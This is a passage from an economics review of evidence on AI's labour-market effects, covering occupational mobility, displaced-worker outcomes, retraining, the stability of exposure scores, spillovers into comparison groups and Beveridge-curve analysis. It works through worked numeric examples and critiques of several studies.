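The 3.4 is harder to interpret. Many declining occupations need little training and lose staff quickly, so they may have more openings than their size suggests, and the model uses size as a stand-in for openings. AI could also play a part, but the study has no comparison group of workers with low exposure, and the timing makes a large role unlikely. Song and colleagues used only even years, so three of their four survey rounds came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The exposed occupations that the Bureau expects to shrink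 include telephone operators and typists, which were shrinking long before language models existed. The study is a reasonable guide to how people displaced by AI might move, but it is weak evidence that AI has trapped anyone so far.

The results for pay are also less bleak than the summary suggests. Among people leaving declining occupations for any destination, about 41% moved up, compared with 34% of those leaving stable occupations and 31% of those leaving growing ones. Declining occupations pay less on average, so there is more room above them. The summary's figure of nearly 70% moving sideways or down covers only moves from one declining occupation to another, and it includes any move that raises the occupation's median pay by less than 5%. All of these percentages are predictions for one type of worker (white, aged 35 to 56, with a high school education), and they compare occupational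 medians, not the person's own wages.

The Oxford simulation assumed that 19% of American workers change occupation each year. If the true rate were nearer the 10% that Song and colleagues found for exposed workers, the same calculation would give an unemployed person a chance of about 0.76, instead of 0.55, of staying in their old occupation. Displaced workers would then spread less widely, and more of the competition for jobs would be within their own occupation.

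### People who lost their jobs

The movers in that study include people who left for something better. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei looked only at people who had lost a job involuntarily, using a government survey carried out every two years that covered more than 15,000 people displaced between 2016 and 2025. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Among those from exposed jobs, people aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger people about three weeks longer.

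Mei judged these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. In April, Goldman had published a study of four decades of layoffs caused by technology, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Workers who lost jobs to technology had slower real earnings growth than other displaced workers and remained more likely to lose work again. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as the rest. Many workers in exposed occupations are fairly well placed to change jobs, according to the index of adaptive capacity in Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*.

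The subheading of Lichtenberg's October article adds that the new job is also AI-exposed. If most of these workers do move into exposed jobs, they would mainly compete with other people in exposed occupations, not with childcare workers. That would be bad for both groups, as in Fan's account of shocks that hit neighbouring occupations together. Because workers can move from one exposed occupation to another, counting occupation changes is a poor way to measure how many escape exposure. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank EIG, separately measures whether exposed workers are in a different occupation a year later and whether they are in a less exposed one.

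Goldman's figures have several weaknesses as evidence about AI. Mei classified people by the exposure of the job they lost, not the reason they lost it. Professionals often search for longer anyway, so some of the extra month may be unrelated to AI. The latest survey recorded people's situation in January 2026, when few of those who lost a job in 2025 had been out of it for a full year, so the one-year figure is probably based on a small group.

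Like comparisons of exposed and unexposed workers' pay, this comparison shows only the gap between the two groups, so it also hides indirect losses. Displaced workers in general seem to be faring worse. Among people who had held a full-time job for at least three years, lost it and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. More competition for jobs could explain the drop, but so could an ordinary slowdown.

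The survey leaves out people who never had a job to lose. Goldman's data would therefore miss the indirect loss to a graduate who can't find a first job because experienced people are applying for it.

### Education and retraining

The International Monetary Fund study *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) divides exposed jobs by complementarity, which exposure scores leave out. Complementarity means how likely AI is to help the people doing a job instead of replacing them. In past job histories from Britain and Brazil, college-educated workers had moved from exposed jobs with low complementarity to those with high complementarity more easily than other workers. The histories predate generative AI, so they are evidence of who can change jobs but not of AI's effects.

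Governments often propose retraining for people who find such moves difficult. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million records from the main US federal programme, covering 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% of participants received any training. Much of the rest of the programme helps people look for work.

Jacobs and Canedy built an index of success that runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no change. Half of it comes from the change in a person's wages, a quarter from the change in how much routine mental work their job involves, and a quarter from the change in routine manual work. The median score was 0.01 and the mean 0.05. The wage part averaged 0.11 and each of the routine parts 0.01, so most of the small improvement was in pay, and participants' work hardly became less routine. About 45% returned to the same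 industry and 27% to the same occupation.

So by this measure, which is for older kinds of automation, the programme rarely moved people away from work that machines could do. Jacobs and Canedy avoided AI exposure scores partly because AI had barely affected jobs before 2023. They point out that someone who moves into less routine work could count as a success in their index while becoming more exposed to AI.

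Their results probably overstate the programme's benefits, because they had to leave out people with no earnings afterwards. Missing data are a bigger problem. In a random 10% sample of the records, they could calculate the index for only 22,972 cases, or about 1%.

The share of people who changed occupation is the useful figure for indirect losses. If 27% returned to their old occupation, almost three-quarters did not, whereas 45% of unemployed people who find work in the Oxford simulation change occupation. Most participants were unemployed when they entered the programme and many were poor, so they may have taken whatever job they could get. They may therefore spread across many more occupations than the average worker and compete more for jobs outside their old field.

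Whether that hurts other applicants depends on which jobs the participants take. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40% end up in low-paid, high-demand support jobs, such as nursing assistant. If those occupations have plenty of vacancies, the harm to other applicants is probably small.

### Exposed occupations at the centre of the network

*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) places exposure scores on a map of overlap between US occupations, drawn with the method of Mealy and colleagues. The most exposed groups (management, office and administrative support, and business and finance) are in the middle, with production and construction jobs at one edge and healthcare at another. A central position might help affected workers because their skills connect to many other kinds of work, but it might also spread the damage to those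 occupations. The paper suggests that an occupation's "net exposure" could be higher than its own score if it is closely tied to badly affected occupations.

The hiring formula from the Oxford simulation helps show how both could happen. Suppose an occupation loses 100 workers, and every occupation they could enter has 20 vacancies and 20 applicants of its own. The 100 workers spread evenly over 20 neighbouring occupations in the central case and over only two in the outlying case.

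| After one round of hiring | Central occupation, 20 neighbours | Outlying occupation, 2 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers who find a job | 57 | 28 |
| Indirect job losses in each neighbouring occupation | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Indirect job losses in total | 25 | 14 |

Displaced workers from the central occupation do much better, and they have little effect on any one neighbouring occupation. But the total number of indirect losses is higher, as it was when the typists could move equally easily to every occupation. These losses are also harder to see, because no survey could distinguish a loss of one or two jobs per occupation from noise.

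The example assumes that the neighbours are still hiring normally. In the actual network, the groups in the middle are exposed too, so if AI reduced demand for all of them at once, much of the advantage of having many neighbours would disappear. The network is also a weak basis for forecasts, because its exposure figures are averages for broad groups, which hide large differences between occupations, and its links represent shared activities, not recorded moves. Nobody has shown that a laid-off office manager uses all the routes that a central position appears to offer.

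### Who gets crowded out

All of these records follow the people who left, and none cover the applicants they competed with for new jobs. Song and colleagues have data on each mover's destination, Mei on how long each displaced worker searched, and Jacobs and Canedy on each participant's new industry. The records include a typist who became a childcare worker, but not the person who would otherwise have got that job.

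Even with good data, it is difficult to measure how laid-off workers affect the people they compete with for jobs. A researcher could compare childcare applicants in a city where banks have laid off thousands of clerks with those in a city where they haven't. But laid-off clerks also spend less and may take their own children out of childcare, so there would be fewer childcare jobs even if no clerk applied for one. Isolating the effect of competition requires something that changes how many people search for jobs, or how hard they search, without changing local spending much.

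Economists have found such cases, though not with AI. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested job-search help for young, educated unemployed people in France. They randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each local area, then randomly chose who got the offer. This let them compare people without help in areas where many rivals had it with similar people in areas where nobody did. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but the gains faded and came partly at the expense of eligible people who had not received help. The harm was greater where jobs were scarce and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers.

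Lalive, Landais and Zweimüller (2015), in *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs*, studied the reverse case in Austria. The government greatly extended unemployment benefits for some older workers in certain regions, and those workers searched less. Unemployed people in the same regions who did not qualify then found jobs faster and were less likely to become long-term unemployed. The effect disappeared when the government ended the scheme.

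Together these results are good evidence that job seekers affect one another's chances, and the French result on scarce jobs fits the matching theory. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is across occupations. The French rivals were people with similar education looking for similar work, while the childcare worker's rivals come from a different occupation and may be less attractive to employers. If employers prefer experienced applicants, they would turn the typist away, and the indirect loss would be smaller than in the Oxford simulation, where employers choose at random.

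Application records could settle this for AI. Job sites record who applied for each childcare vacancy, what each applicant did before and, sometimes, whom the employer hired. Researchers could use this data to test whether applicants with childcare experience were less likely to get a job when more former office workers applied, and whether employers treated the two groups alike.

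## Statistical tests of exposure scores

Few researchers have application records, so most tests of exposure scores use outcomes that governments and payroll companies track. The usual test compares people in high-scoring occupations with people in low-scoring ones over the same period. Recent results range from no difference to a 19% shortfall in jobs for young workers.

### Scores and unemployment claims

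Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, gathered monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits in every US state from 2010 to 2020, grouped by their last occupation. They defined each occupational group's unemployment risk as the number of recipients divided by the total of recipients and employed workers. They then tested how much existing exposure scores could explain of the variation in this risk across groups, states and months.

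On their own, the scores explained little of the variation. Frey and Osborne's accounted for 0.1%, and the best single score, which Arntz and colleagues built in response, accounted for 10.7%. Twelve scores combined in one model accounted for 29.8%. A model with education, skills, state and time but no exposure scores explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues interpret this increase of about 18 percentage points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they acknowledge that their study does not establish cause.

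These percentages measure how much variation the scores explain, whether higher scores go with more unemployment or less. In the combined model, with the other scores held constant, higher values on several scores, including the 2023 language-model measure and the 2018 machine-learning measure, went with lower unemployment risk. Exposure to robots and use of computers went with higher risk. So the result supports combining scores to forecast unemployment, but a high value on any one of them is not a reliable warning.

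The data also cover only about 22 occupational groups. Twelve scores can fit most of the differences between 22 groups, including differences unrelated to technology, such as the higher layoff rate in construction, where firms let people go between projects. Frank and colleagues tested the model on records left out of the fitting, but that check is weak if those records cover the same groups in other months and states. The data end in 2020, so the test cannot show how language models have affected jobs.

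Indirect job losses could make accurate exposure scores look like poor predictors of unemployment. If displaced typists compete for childcare jobs, unemployed childcare workers stay on benefits for longer, and unemployment risk rises in childcare, which has a low score. This weakens the relation between scores and unemployment, even though typing, the automated occupation, was correctly given a high score.

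### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known recent test, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. It follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees and sorts occupations into fifths by their 2023 language-model score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace with the others.

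Many people still quote the 16% relative decline reported in the November 2025 version. That figure came from a statistical model that removes shocks to individual firms, so it isn't comparable with the new measure, which already showed a 15% gap in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no similar gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more left, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use the Claude models to automate tasks.

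Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, and there are substantial reasons for caution. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9. Hardly any of the least exposed occupations employ many graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from generally weaker demand for young graduates. The exposed occupations also did unusually well in 2020, and about 13 of the roughly 30 points they have since lost relative to the least exposed only reverse that pandemic gain.

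The ADP payroll sample may also differ from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it was about 2 points and could easily have been zero. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 19% as a national figure.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), a newer study, does find a decline in national data. It used language models to score every occupation at four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to AI agents, and tested whether occupations whose scores rose most did worse afterwards. In the Current Population Survey, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% from early 2023 to early 2026 for each standard deviation of increase in its score. One standard deviation is about 12 points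 on a 100-point scale, roughly the difference between office support and computing. The same test on years before ChatGPT showed no similar decline.

For workers of all ages, the estimated fall was about 2%, which is not distinguishable from zero, and unemployment did not rise significantly. These results replace those of a 2025 version by Dominski and Lee, which found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in highly exposed occupations generally, according to Lund and colleagues. The decline among young workers shrinks by up to half when the researchers account for how common remote work is in each occupation.

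Most of the decline came from office and administrative work, especially customer service. Computing occupations, whose scores rose most, contributed only 2% of it. Young people without a degree account for much of the decline, contrary to what most commentary about struggling graduates suggests.

Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations stayed flat, but this is weak reassurance because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. If a call centre stops hiring, a school leaver it would have taken on may be counted as an unemployed shop assistant or have no occupation in the data.

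### Studies that find little or no effect

EIG compared unemployment rates by exposure in the same national survey. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. EIG repeated the analysis with five scores. With two of them, both of which used language models as raters, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 points more for the most exposed workers than for everyone else. EIG concluded that AI had not had a meaningful effect so far.

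A larger rise among the least exposed might also reflect displaced workers crowding into their occupations, but EIG's figures count against that explanation. The share of highly exposed workers who had moved to a less exposed occupation a year later was well below its 2018 level. That measure leaves out people who never got an exposed job.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large Danish surveys of chatbot use to government records of pay and hours. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups over the same period. Most employers in exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives and workers reported being more productive, but the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero for both individuals and workplaces. The earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than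 2% two years after the chatbots arrived, including in early-career jobs. It also found that chatbot adopters were more likely to switch occupation, with no net change in their hours or pay.

Timing explains some of the disagreement with the American results. EIG's data stop in early 2025. Dominski and colleagues find a decline of 3% to 5% among young workers over three-year periods ending in 2025, and about 8% over periods ending in 2026. The studies also measure different outcomes. If firms keep their existing staff and advertise fewer junior jobs, pay and hours for people already in work can hold steady while the number of young workers falls. But national data from Denmark's neighbours also show little effect on the young, so American conditions may matter as much as the choice of outcome.

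### The choice of rating model

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) is the replication mentioned earlier, in which mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters. Its three newer models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the rater. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

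Yin and colleagues then used the different sets of scores to estimate AI's effect on the labour market. Estimates for individuals varied 2.4-fold in size. Estimates for counties ranged from a statistically significant fall to an insignificant rise, with only the rater changed. A rater that gave every task uniformly higher scores could not reverse the sign, because the counties would stay in the same order. The models must therefore disagree about which counties are more exposed, as well as about the overall level of exposure.

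Raters agree much better under other rubrics, as in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. Dominski and colleagues asked three models about smaller pieces of each task, and the resulting occupation scores had pairwise correlations above 0.9. The levels still differed, but this matters less for a study of which occupations' scores rose most. The instability may therefore come from the 2023 rubric, which asks a model to judge what "a model" could do, but this is a guess. Until this is settled, it is sensible to repeat each test with several scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with five other measures and found with each that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%.

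### When displaced workers join the comparison group

All of these tests subtract one group's change from another's. The measured gap is

measured gap = effect of AI on exposed occupations − effect of AI on less exposed occupations

The difference in outcomes between more and less exposed occupations equals AI's effect on the more exposed ones only if AI has no effect on the others. Clinical trials rely on the same kind of assumption, that treating some patients doesn't affect those taking the placebo. In a labour market, the assumption fails when displaced workers apply for jobs in less exposed occupations.

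In an invented example, 1,000 people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones. Employers cut 100 of the exposed jobs, and 60 of the people who lost them find work in the less exposed occupations. If those 60 jobs add to the existing 1,000, employment there rises to 1,060. A researcher would measure a 10% fall in one group and a 6% rise in the other, a gap of 16 percentage points. Total employment falls 2%, from 2,000 to 1,960.

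The table adds two other ways in which the same 100 direct job losses could play out.

| What happens to the 100 displaced workers | Less exposed employment | Measured gap | Fall in total employment | Who is out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 take additional jobs in less exposed occupations | 1,060 | 16 points | 2% | 40 displaced workers |
| 60 take jobs there that other applicants would have got | 1,000 | 10 points | 5% | 40 displaced workers, 60 others |
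| None of them finds work | 1,000 | 10 points | 5% | 100 displaced workers |

The gap is largest in the case with the least harm. The last two rows have identical employment data, although one includes 60 indirect job losses among people whose own work AI did not touch. A more precise estimate or a better exposure score would not distinguish them.

When the outcome is the chance of finding work, the error goes the other way, and the comparison understates AI's effect. Suppose the job-finding rate is 60% in both groups before AI. Afterwards it is 45% for people from exposed occupations and 50% for the rest, because displaced workers are competing for the same openings. The gap between the groups is 5 points, but their rates fell by 15 and 10 points. With 100 unemployed people in each group, 25 fewer find a job, and the gap accounts for only 5 of them.

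In practice, nobody would know whether the 10-point fall in the second group was related to AI or was just an ordinary slowdown. Researchers subtract the change in a comparison group to remove the effect of slowdowns, which hit everyone, but this also removes the effect of competition from displaced workers.

The payroll figures for young workers closely resemble the first row of the table. Of every 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 570 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. By June 2026, about 507 worked in those occupations and 473 in the others, or 980 in all. Young people's total employment therefore fell by only 2%, even though the growth rates of the two groups of occupations differed by 21 percentage points. If all the growth in less exposed occupations came from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs, the decline caused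 by AI would be 11% rather than 19%.

But most of that growth was probably ordinary. In the same less exposed occupations, employment grew by 5% to 16% in every age group, with no clear pattern by age, so young workers were not entering in unusually large numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations. These checks suggest that the 19% is not badly inflated. They cannot rule out the case in the second row, in which newcomers get jobs that other people would otherwise have got and headcount does not change.

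The national estimate also depends a good deal on its comparison group. About two-fifths of the decline that Dominski and colleagues measured among workers under 30 comes from occupations whose scores rose less than average, because young employment held up or grew there. Registered nurses contribute as much as customer service representatives to the estimate for young people without a degree, even though the number of young nurses without a degree rose. Some of these new nurses might have become office workers if not for AI, but others became nurses because hospitals needed more of them.

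Monthly interviews with the same people roughly show how young workers move into and out of exposed occupations. The number entering from other occupations did not change. The number entering from unemployment or from outside the labour force fell by about 0.5 a month for every 100 young workers, but this estimate is only weakly significant. There is little sign that more young workers left exposed occupations. If workers are spilling into other occupations at all, they are probably mostly first-time job seekers who apply elsewhere, but the survey does not record which job people would otherwise have taken.

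### What the scores are still good for

Exposure scores can help someone decide which occupations to watch for early job losses, even if they don't measure the total harm. That decision needs a ranking, and the scores provide a reasonably good one. Dominski and colleagues compared the 2023 score, with full credit for tasks that need added software, against a survey of American workers in 141 occupations. The score's correlation with the share of workers who said they used generative AI at work was 0.73. The survey measured use rather than job loss, but a score unrelated to use would not help with that decision.

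The ranking is less accurate at the top. Computer programmers had the largest increase in exposure of any occupation, but the fall in young people's employment was mainly in office work. A government that funded help for the highest-scoring occupations in 2023 would have spent much of the money on programmers and less on call-centre staff.

Indirect effects may also be small while displacement is small. Suppose the less exposed occupations have 1,000 unemployed people and 1,000 vacancies, and half of the unemployed find a job each month. If 20 displaced workers join the search, the matching function implies that the job-finding rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, too small a change to detect in any of these studies. If 400 join, it falls to about 42%. A comparison of exposed and less exposed workers is therefore close to right at first but becomes less accurate as AI displaces more people, which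 is when governments will most want to rely on it.

The calculation spreads the newcomers over every less exposed occupation. If they all headed for childcare, even 20 could matter a great deal there.

A gap of zero between exposed and unexposed occupations is still decent evidence against large harm. Large losses could leave no gap only if displaced workers spread the damage almost evenly across both groups, and Fan's estimates of how hard it is to move between cognitive and manual work make that unlikely. The Danish null result therefore probably does not mask large losses among manual workers such as roofers.

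### Designs that could detect indirect losses

A researcher can avoid the contaminated comparison by comparing places instead of occupations. If the 2,000 workers in the table made up one city, the researcher could compare it with a similar city that has few exposed jobs. Relative to the second city, total employment would fall by 2% in the first row and 5% in the others, which is correct in each case. To find out who bears the loss, the researcher would also compare job-finding rates in low-scoring occupations across the two cities, much as the French job-search experiment compared areas. Dominski and colleagues cite studies of import competition and industrial robots that captured wider effects by looking at more aggregated units.

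Regional comparisons also have weaknesses. The effects of lower spending by laid-off workers can be mistaken for those of competition, as with the bank clerks, and some people move away. Any effect that reaches both cities still cancels out of the comparison. Yin and colleagues' county estimates changed sign depending on the rater, so the choice of rater could decide the result.

A result can also depend mostly on data from a few places. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines a published index of AI hiring in 24 European countries and finds that the sample is equivalent to only about 2.3 independent observations. The smallest effect the sample could reliably detect was about 4.5 times the estimated effect. The index is not an exposure score, but tests of exposure scores would have the same problem if most exposed jobs were in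 a handful of cities. Adding years of data from those cities would not help much.

The other design stays with occupations but scores each one twice. For occupation *j*, the ordinary score is E_j. The neighbour score is the average exposure of the occupations that its outside recruits come from:

N_j = Σ w_ij × E_i

Here w_ij is the share of people entering *j* from other occupations who came from *i*, measured before the technology arrived. Suppose two occupations have an ordinary score of 0.1. One draws half of its outside recruits from office jobs that score 0.8 and half from jobs that score 0.1, so its neighbour score is 0.45. The other recruits only from jobs that score 0.1, so its neighbour score is 0.1. If unemployed people's chances of finding work fall further in the first occupation than in the second, the ordinary scores cannot explain the difference, which is evidence of indirect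 losses. Across all occupations, the test is whether the neighbour score N_j still predicts job-finding once the model allows for the ordinary score E_j.

This test will be hard to run. Neighbouring occupations tend to have similar scores, so an occupation's own score and its neighbour score mostly rise and fall together, and the test depends on the occupations where they differ. Neighbours may also decline together for other reasons, such as a slump in an industry that employs both. The neighbour score also does not account for how many people an occupation hires from other occupations, so a researcher would need to scale it down for jobs with strict entry requirements.

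Sample size may be the hardest constraint. When Dominski and colleagues counted young people entering exposed occupations from every source, the estimated fall was about as large as its standard error. Benefit records cover every claimant, so they could provide a large enough sample, but Frank and colleagues had them only for broad occupational groups, one of which includes childcare workers, hairdressers and fitness trainers.

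## Vacancy and unemployment data since 2022

National statistics report how many jobs are open and how many people are looking for work. Exposure scores leave out both. Most of these statistics cover the whole country or broad groups. Still, if displaced office workers were crowding into other occupations in large numbers, the statistics should eventually show it.

### The United States on its Beveridge curve

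The US job vacancy rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, during the boom after the pandemic, and fell to 4.0% in December 2025 (Irwin, 2026, *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields*). By October 2026 it had risen to 4.6%, the highest since May 2024.

The table sets these rates beside unemployment. Its last two columns show how far out the Beveridge curve lies. The balance between people losing and finding jobs implies that

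s/m = u^a × v^(1−a) / (1 − u)

so a larger ratio of separations to matching efficiency means a curve further from the origin. The result depends on the exponent a, and published estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Month | Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate | Vacancies per unemployed person | s/m if a = 0.5 | s/m if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7.5% | 3.6% | 2.1 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
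| December 2025 | 4.0% | 4.5% (November) | 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 1.1 | 0.045 | 0.044 |

With the conventional exponent of 0.5, the Beveridge curve moved inward by about 18% between March 2022 and December 2025. With an exponent of 0.7, it hardly moved, and the economy mostly slid down a steep curve. Since December 2025, vacancies have risen and unemployment has fallen, which looks like a move back up the same curve under either exponent. So the curve has not shifted outward while language models have spread.

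The Beveridge curve still lies a little outside its position in the 2010s. In *The Beveridge curve remains outward-shifted*, Poleg fitted a line to the monthly figures for 2010 to 2019 and found that the vacancy rate since 2023 has averaged about 0.4 percentage points above the line's prediction for the same unemployment rate. That gap is equivalent to roughly a third of a percentage point of unemployment. Much of it is probably left over from the pandemic, since the curve was at least as far out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

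Unemployment fell again, to 4.0% in November 2026 from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the latest release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000, but the number in work also fell, by 123,000, so the labour force shrank by just over a million. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at its November 2025 level, with the same number in work, unemployment in November 2026 would have been about 5.1%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, also reports one economist's view that the same figures show full employment, with demand for workers pressing against a shrinking supply.

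Unemployment figures can miss indirect job losses because someone who loses out to displaced workers and stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed. If many people had done so, the number who want a job but aren't searching should be growing. In November it fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million, and only 328,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available. Monthly figures are noisy, but these show no sign that many people have dropped out this way.

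### Why the curve moved

Part of the apparent change in matching efficiency reflects changes in who is looking for work. The usual measure of labour market tightness counts only the unemployed as job seekers, so Abraham and colleagues divide vacancies by "effective searchers", who also include employed people looking for another job and people outside the labour force.

Suppose 100 unemployed people compete for 100 vacancies with other job seekers, whose search is equivalent to that of another 100 unemployed people. In a matching function with an efficiency of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.5, employers make about 71 hires. If employed people then search less, so that the other job seekers are equivalent to only 44 unemployed people, hires fall to 60. Someone who counted only the unemployed would conclude that matching had become 15% less efficient, when hires fell because employed people searched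 less. Matching can also appear to improve when displaced workers apply for new jobs before their old ones end and skip unemployment, because hires then rise relative to the number of unemployed people.

*The U.S. Labor Market*, the Chicago Fed article, uses a statistical model of 18 quarterly series going back about 70 years. The model sorts unexpected changes into five kinds. Changes in labour supply and matching efficiency shift the Beveridge curve, while changes in wage bargaining, total demand and total supply move the economy along it.

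On this accounting, strong demand kept unemployment low in 2022 and 2023, and labour supply has been the main reason since. Vacancies fell in 2023 and 2024 mostly because of wage bargaining and matching efficiency, and more recently because of demand and supply in about equal parts. The Chicago economists conclude that the curve shifted during the recovery but that the current mix of factors mainly moves the economy along it.

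None of the five kinds is technology. AI could show up as weaker matching, weaker demand for labour or higher output, and the model could not separate its effects from other causes. The model's forecast has not held up especially well either. It put vacancies just under 4% of the labour force and unemployment around 4.5%, but by October 2026 they were about 4.5% and 4.1%. Those figures are closer to the article's scenario of faster investment, which it suggests wider AI adoption might cause.

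### Tightness by AI exposure

Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) make the most direct link between exposure scores and matching theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They estimated vacancies and unemployed people separately for workers with high and low AI exposure.

The official vacancy survey does not break down openings by occupation, so Ahn and Carollo estimated vacancies for each occupation using online job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. They multiplied each occupation's share of an industry's advertisements by the official number of openings in that industry each month. If banks have 300,000 openings and 4% of bank advertisements are for accountants, that makes 12,000 vacancies for accountants. Adding up the industries gives the total for each occupation.

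The estimate of job seekers in each occupation divides the official unemployment total according to where unemployed people found work over the previous 12 months. If 3% of those hires were in childcare, 3% of the unemployed count as seeking childcare jobs. This improves on counting people by their last job, because a former typist who is moving into childcare is counted with childcare.

They measured exposure with the GPT-4 version of the 2023 β score. To estimate where firms use AI, they calculated the share of job advertisements in each industry that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. This is an imperfect measure of adoption because it reflects what employers want from new hires, but it rises with the share of firms in an industry that tell the Census Bureau they use AI. They then split both measures at their averages to form four groups.

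| Exposure / adoption | Share of labour force | Examples | Monthly job-loss rate, average since 2012 | Monthly job-finding rate, average since 2012 | Change in unemployment rate, late 2022 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | 43% | Waiters, construction labourers | 1.8% | 28.5% | +0.4 points |
| Low / high | 6% | Power-line installers | 1.5% | 25.3% | Slightly down |
| High / low | 27% | Hospital nurses | 0.8% | 26.4% | About +0.5 points |
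| High / high | 24% | Software developers, lawyers | 0.7% | 22.9% | Just under +1 point |

Workers with high exposure in high-adoption industries still have lower unemployment than workers with low exposure in low-adoption industries, but their unemployment has risen more. In most downturns, the least exposed workers suffer first. Labour market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed person, has been below its pre-pandemic level since 2023 for highly exposed workers but has largely returned to that level for less exposed workers.

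Ahn and Carollo attribute the difference to hiring rather than layoffs. Since late 2022 the job-finding rate has fallen steadily in the high/high group and much less in the others, while job-loss rates have moved about equally in all four groups. Highly exposed workers have also changed employers less often. Those who stayed with their employer have increasingly reported changes in their work activities, which suggests that firms are rearranging tasks among existing staff.

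The conclusion about hiring is probably right, but the job-loss figures need closer examination. At the high/high group's average rates, unemployment settles at 3.0%. A four-percentage-point fall in the job-finding rate would raise it to 3.6%, and so would a rise in the job-loss rate from 0.7% to 0.85%. A rise that small is hard to see on a chart, and Ahn and Carollo report that job losses edged up among highly exposed workers in 2025 and 2026.

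Pay growth also shows signs of weaker demand. Before language models, hourly pay grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation increase in exposure. Since then, the advantage has been about half that.

### The hirability index and the natural rate

Highly exposed workers are better educated and older on average, so differences between the groups might have nothing to do with AI. To account for this, Ahn and Carollo estimated how an unemployed person's chance of finding a job within a month depends on exposure, adoption, age, sex, education and labor market tightness in the person's occupation. They call the predicted chance the hirability index. Using about 44,000 observations from 2023 onward, they found that the chance is 1.1 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure and about 2 points lower for each additional standard deviation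 of adoption.

They then measured how much the index varies across people. The variation was fairly flat until late 2022 and then rose. The rise disappeared when they removed the AI terms from the prediction, so they conclude that AI caused it.

That conclusion is too strong. Ahn and Carollo estimated the relation only on data since 2023 and applied it to every year back to 2012. An occupation's exposure score is fixed, so most of the widening must come from the adoption measure, which rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. An industry whose advertisements mention AI more often gets a lower hirability index whether or not its job seekers are finding work more slowly. Some of the gap is also old, since the high/high group's job-finding rate has averaged well below the low/low group's since 2012. The fall in actual job-finding rates is better evidence than the index.

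The index matters because Ahn and Carollo use it to estimate the effect on the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain without the ups and downs of the business cycle. They start from Jackman and Roper's count of the unemployed people who would have to change sector to make tightness equal everywhere. Because job-finding chances depend on tightness, a wide spread in one implies a wide spread in the other. Writing D for the spread (the standard deviation of job-finding chances), their approximation is

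structural unemployment ≈ u × D / ((1 − a) × f × √(2π))

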